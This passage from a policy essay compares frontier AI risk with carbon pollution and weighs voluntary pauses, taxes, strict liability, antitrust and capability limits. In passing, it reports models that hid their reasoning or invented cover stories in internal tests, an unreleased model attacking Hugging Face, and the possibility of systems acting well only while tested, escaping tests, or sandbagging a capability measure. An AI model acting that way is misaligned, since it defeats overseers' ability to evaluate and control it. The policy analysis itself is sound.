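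During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

The pauses are the best evidence that AI companies behave differently from oil companies. An oil company would probably not close its wells for eleven days because its own scientists were worried about the climate. OpenAI may have paused partly because the harm from AI was easier to trace than the harm from oil. Its agents had appeared on federal websites under OpenAI's name or a similar one, and lawmakers were already pressing the company, so it had selfish reasons to stop as well as altruistic ones.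 The pauses were also short, and OpenAI was free to decide when it was safe to resume. President Trump, meanwhile, said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based this on more than two dozen sources. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees who understood the consequences of a release feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

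Both companies told Mills they might move more slowly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it had delayed training one recent model to improve security and might hold back in future "even when it costs us". The fears of anonymous employees show that people close to the decision see the conflict between private gain and public risk that Carlsmith described, though they do not show that executives will release a model they believe to be unsafe.

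Some of those people suggest keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This is less safe than leaving oil in the ground, because an AI system can do harm before anyone sells it. For example, an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Alexander had taken nearly the opposite position in 2022, when he thought the alliance between safety researchers and the companies was worth keeping. The events of that autumn gave some support to both views. Researchers inside OpenAI helped to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, which they could hardly have done from outside. But if executives override them when the most money is at stake, their presence may mainly help the companies look responsible.

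Where safety researchers go after leaving a company also matters. Those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic added another frontier developer to the race that Amodei now wants to slow.

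## Whether AI risk can be priced or limited like carbon

Cautious employees and voluntary pauses do little to change a developer's incentives. Governments change polluters' incentives by taxing the harm, letting victims sue for it, or limiting the activity that causes it. If releasing a dangerous AI system is like burning coal, versions of these remedies should work for AI too.

### A tax when people disagree about the risk

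*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) uses a mathematical model to test whether a Pigouvian tax would lead an AI developer to make the right decisions. In the model, the developer has already built an algorithm and can sell it in two periods, the short run and the long run. It charges each user the full value of the product. But each extra user does a little harm to everyone, including the developer, and nobody knows in advance how much.

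The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once, or test it on a small group first and then decide whether to release it more widely. A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm, and a large enough test is certain to reveal it.

Suppose there are 999 households and one developer, and a licence sells for $100. Left alone, the developer considers only its own share of the harm, so it will sell unless an extra user costs it more than $100. But society loses from the sale if an extra user costs the 1,000 parties more than 10 cents each.

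If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, the regulator can solve this by billing the developer afterwards for the damage. If they disagree, the bill may not deter the developer. Suppose the regulator expects each user to do 20 cents of harm to each person, or $200 in total, while the developer expects 5 cents, or $50. The developer releases the product because it expects to make $50 on each licence after paying the bill, though the regulator expects society to lose $100. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are the more optimistic side, which is plausible because people who think a product is dangerous are less likely to build it. As Barnett's objection about ignorance would suggest, billing for actual damage gives a selfish developer a reason to avoid harming others, but it doesn't correct mistaken optimism about the risk.

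The regulator could instead charge $200 per licence in advance, based on its own estimate. This would stop a harmful final release whatever the developer believed, but an optimistic developer would still want to test on too many people, because it expects good results and a profitable launch. The ideal tax would correct for that optimism, but the regulator can't observe how optimistic a developer is, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was.

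Guerreiro and his colleagues therefore propose a two-stage policy instead of a tax. The regulator first approves the algorithm or requires a test with a maximum number of users. After seeing the test results, the regulator approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw it. In the model, this gives the best outcome even if the developer could not pay for the damage. Britain's financial regulator has let firms test new products in a similar way since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed.

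The result depends on some generous assumptions. In an earlier version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chose how innovative to make the algorithm, and the testing policy did not guarantee the best outcome. Both versions assume that harm grows with the number of users and ends when the product is withdrawn. Neither assumption is safe for misaligned power-seeking. A system might behave well only during the test, or escape from it, and the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had no customers.

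### Whether each developer adds the same risk

A carbon tax can charge everyone the same rate because the harm is roughly proportional to the tonnes emitted. With AI, the first developer to reach a new capability may add most of the risk. For example, five companies might build systems with the same dangerous ability. The first might add a 1% risk of catastrophe because nobody has dealt with such a system before, and the others might add 0.1% each because people have since learned how to contain it. If the companies split a tax on the total risk equally, the first would pay for less than a third of the risk it added, and each of the others would pay for nearly three times its own. The first company probably also has the most to gain from deploying its system, so the tax is least likely to deter the company that adds the most risk.

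This objection is good, but it can be overstated. The harm from carbon is not perfectly proportional to emissions either, since one more tonne might push the climate past a tipping point. Later AI developers may be more careless than the first, or may publish their models so that nobody can recall them. And if each deployment carries an independent risk, the number of deployments matters a great deal. In principle, a government could charge the leader a higher rate, but it would need to know before deployment which system had the new ability and how dangerous it was.

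Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, generally favour AI taxes but are cautious about using them against catastrophe. They accept that developers keep the gains from frontier AI while spreading the risk across society and future generations. They add that the possibility of catastrophe does harm even if it never happens, because people are afraid and take precautions. But they describe the probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative", which makes it hard to set a tax rate.

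For the largest models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits. They concede that this would not price any particular harm and would treat good and bad uses alike. A tax on models above a certain size would be more targeted, but companies could redesign their models to stay just below that size. Faivre and Cen also worry that companies might treat a tax as permission to carry on, which matters most when the damage is irreversible.

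A profits tax on frontier developers could pay for oversight even if it didn't make them more careful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates advanced models, was due to receive at most $10 million in the 2026 budget. Even a small tax could raise many times that amount.

### How much it is worth paying to reduce the risk

Setting a Pigouvian tax requires an estimate of the harm. The economist Charles Jones took a step towards one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by looking at what people gave up to avoid dying of Covid-19. He noted that the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, mostly because people limited their own activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

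Jones then generalized the calculation. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income each year could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending works.

His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

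| Change to the main example | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations, so they suggest that people alive today have selfish reasons to spend much more on safety, though no single person or company has a selfish reason to pay for everyone else's safety.

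The comparison with Covid has limits. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 also understood that doing so lowered their chance of infection, whereas nobody knows how much safer a trillion dollars of government spending would make AI, so Jones had to assume an answer.

Turning his method into a tax is harder still, because the tax would depend on the risk that one deployment adds. At $10 million a life, a deployment that adds a 0.001% risk of killing all 340 million Americans does $34 billion of expected harm. If the added risk is 0.1%, the expected harm is $3.4 trillion. Experts could easily disagree by that factor of 100 about a new system, whereas the plausible estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon in EPA's report differ by a factor of about three. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips used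 for AI and spend the money on safety research, but he does not propose a rate.

Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, argued that such uncertainty is itself a reason to act. He focused on risks with "fat tails", where the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 10% chance, a $10 trillion loss a 2% chance and a $100 trillion loss a 0.4% chance. Their expected costs are $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion, so the least likely disaster has the highest expected cost. The 2026 essay in *Resources* calls AI "climate change on steroids" and applies Weitzman's reasoning to it, by which even a small chance of catastrophe would justify strong precautions.

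Weitzman's reasoning is a good argument for doing something, but it doesn't determine how much to do, because that depends on the part of the risk that people know least about. AI could also have enormous benefits. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI made people live longer. Weitzman's reasoning therefore supports precautions that reduce the danger while keeping most of the benefit, but it less clearly supports stopping AI altogether.

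An AI catastrophe could come much sooner than the worst climate damage, so the *Resources* essay argues that work to reduce the risk must begin immediately. The shorter timeline also makes the discount rate much less important, since even at 7% a year, $1,000 of damage in five years counts as $713 today. Governments can start a carbon tax low and raise it as the evidence improves, but they have less time to learn from mistakes with AI. The average carbon price took ten years to double, and AI developers might build something catastrophic sooner than that.

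### Making developers pay afterwards

Liability avoids some of these problems because a court can rule after the harm has happened. Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble, however careful they were. American courts look mainly at whether an activity is uncommon and whether it remains significantly risky when everyone takes reasonable care. Using AI is common, but building frontier models is not, so the outcome may depend on which activity a court considers.

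The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI this way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that courts in negligence cases rarely consider whether someone should have undertaken an activity at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. An AI company might similarly escape liability by running the standard tests, even if its engineers knew they were inadequate.

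AI suits the courts better than carbon does when it injures someone directly. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a law review article, describes how San Francisco and Oakland sued five oil companies over rising seas. The cities blamed the companies for about 11% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution, which meant that others had caused most of the harm. The article quotes Douglas Kysar, a legal scholar, who thinks tort law is ill-equipped for climate change because it expects one party to injure another directly. An AI system that attacks a hospital's computers would fit that pattern much better.

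But strict liability fails when the harm is too large. If an AI system killed a million people, damages at $10 million each would come to $10 trillion. The developer would go bankrupt long before paying that, and any further harm would cost it nothing more. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed everyone, nobody could sue. Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that it favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes", and Weil replied that this could not deter the worst ones.

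Weil's solution, set out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to make developers pay for catastrophic risk when their systems cause smaller harms. For example, a drug company might use an AI system to recruit patients for a trial, and the system might manipulate people into joining. If some suffered terrible side effects and sued, the company should compensate them, but the case would also show that the developer had released a system that would deceive people and might have done far worse. Weil would add punitive damages for that larger risk, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

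The method works only if there are many small accidents for every catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 small accidents per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure against. If that maximum is $10 billion, the damages could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, such as the million deaths above. With only ten small accidents per catastrophe, they could cover $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. Human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion at the same value per life, so covering it would take eight million small accidents.

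*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that punitive damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that courts might struggle to find smaller harms closely related to the catastrophic risk, and that the damages might be too noisy a signal to make companies more careful.

The most worrying problem, which Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophic one. Carlsmith similarly feared that developers would fix only the visible symptoms of misalignment. Weil proposes that damages be highest when preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That seems right, but a jury would have to decide whether preventing a particular harm would reduce that risk, a question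 AI researchers have not settled.

Another option is to copy the rules for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for certain major accidents, but only up to a cap, so that insurers would be willing to cover them. Weil thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims, but not for preventing catastrophes. Even without a legal cap, bankruptcy limits what a company can pay. For offshore oil drilling, some scholars have suggested combining strict liability with a tax on expected losses beyond what the driller could pay. An AI version would need the same risk estimates that make other AI taxes so difficult.

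Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls liability "actively perverse" in certain important respects. He wants the government or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks in advance. Weil has called liability the best tool for most AI policy problems, but he accepts that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems as they approve drugs. Such an approval system would look a lot like the policy Guerreiro and his colleagues derived from the economics of taxation.

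### Agreements between competitors

Governments can limit a harmful activity directly instead of taxing it. Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits can work better than taxes when a small mistake in the tax would cause a large and harmful change in the activity. Limits may therefore suit AI better if its danger rises sharply beyond some level of ability.

AI companies could agree on limits themselves, but competition law normally forbids rivals to hold back their products together, because such agreements tend to raise prices. When a product does large harm to outsiders, though, restricting it can reduce that harm. For example, when oil-producing countries restrict supply to raise the price, people burn less oil. An agreement to build AI more slowly might similarly reduce the risk, even if customers paid more for less capable products. But it would also give a few companies more power, and each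 would be tempted to break it.

Amodei recognised the legal problem when he called for a slower pace in September 2026, and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work.

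Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They sought to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relied on the companies' own public statements. Much of the alleged coordination took place on the day the essay appeared, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly.

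The evidence of an actual agreement looks weak, since welcoming safety requirements is not obviously a promise to slow down. But the suit shows why companies might want legal protection before they discuss anything more specific. The suit also covers only one side of the externality, the loss to subscribers if their chatbots improve more slowly. Most of the people who would gain from a lower risk of catastrophe are not customers and have no part in the case.

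The plaintiffs have a reasonable point about who should decide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. A public limit would answer that complaint, and it could also bind companies that did not want to join a private agreement.

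### Looking for a unit

A limit requires a measurable quantity. For carbon, that is the tonne emitted, which officials can estimate from the amount and type of fuel burned. A tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, so governments can let companies trade permits to emit it. AI has no such unit, because officials can learn little about an unreleased model from its number of users, or about how well developers control a model from the computing power used to train it.

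A limit could instead use a measure of ability, such as perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has some of the advantages of a tonne of carbon. It is a single number, and companies can calculate it for very different models using the same text. But it doesn't measure much of what makes models capable, such as the ability to carry out a long task. It would also be easy to game, and a company near the limit would have a reason to make its model seem worse at predicting text than it was. The limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This can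 make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text.

Even a perfect measure of an AI model's capability would not measure how dangerous it is, because two equally capable models may differ in whether they would seek power. By contrast, every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm. If companies could trade capability permits, a careless company could buy them from a careful one and increase the risk without exceeding the limit. Governments could also require safeguards, but someone would still have to judge whether they were good enough.
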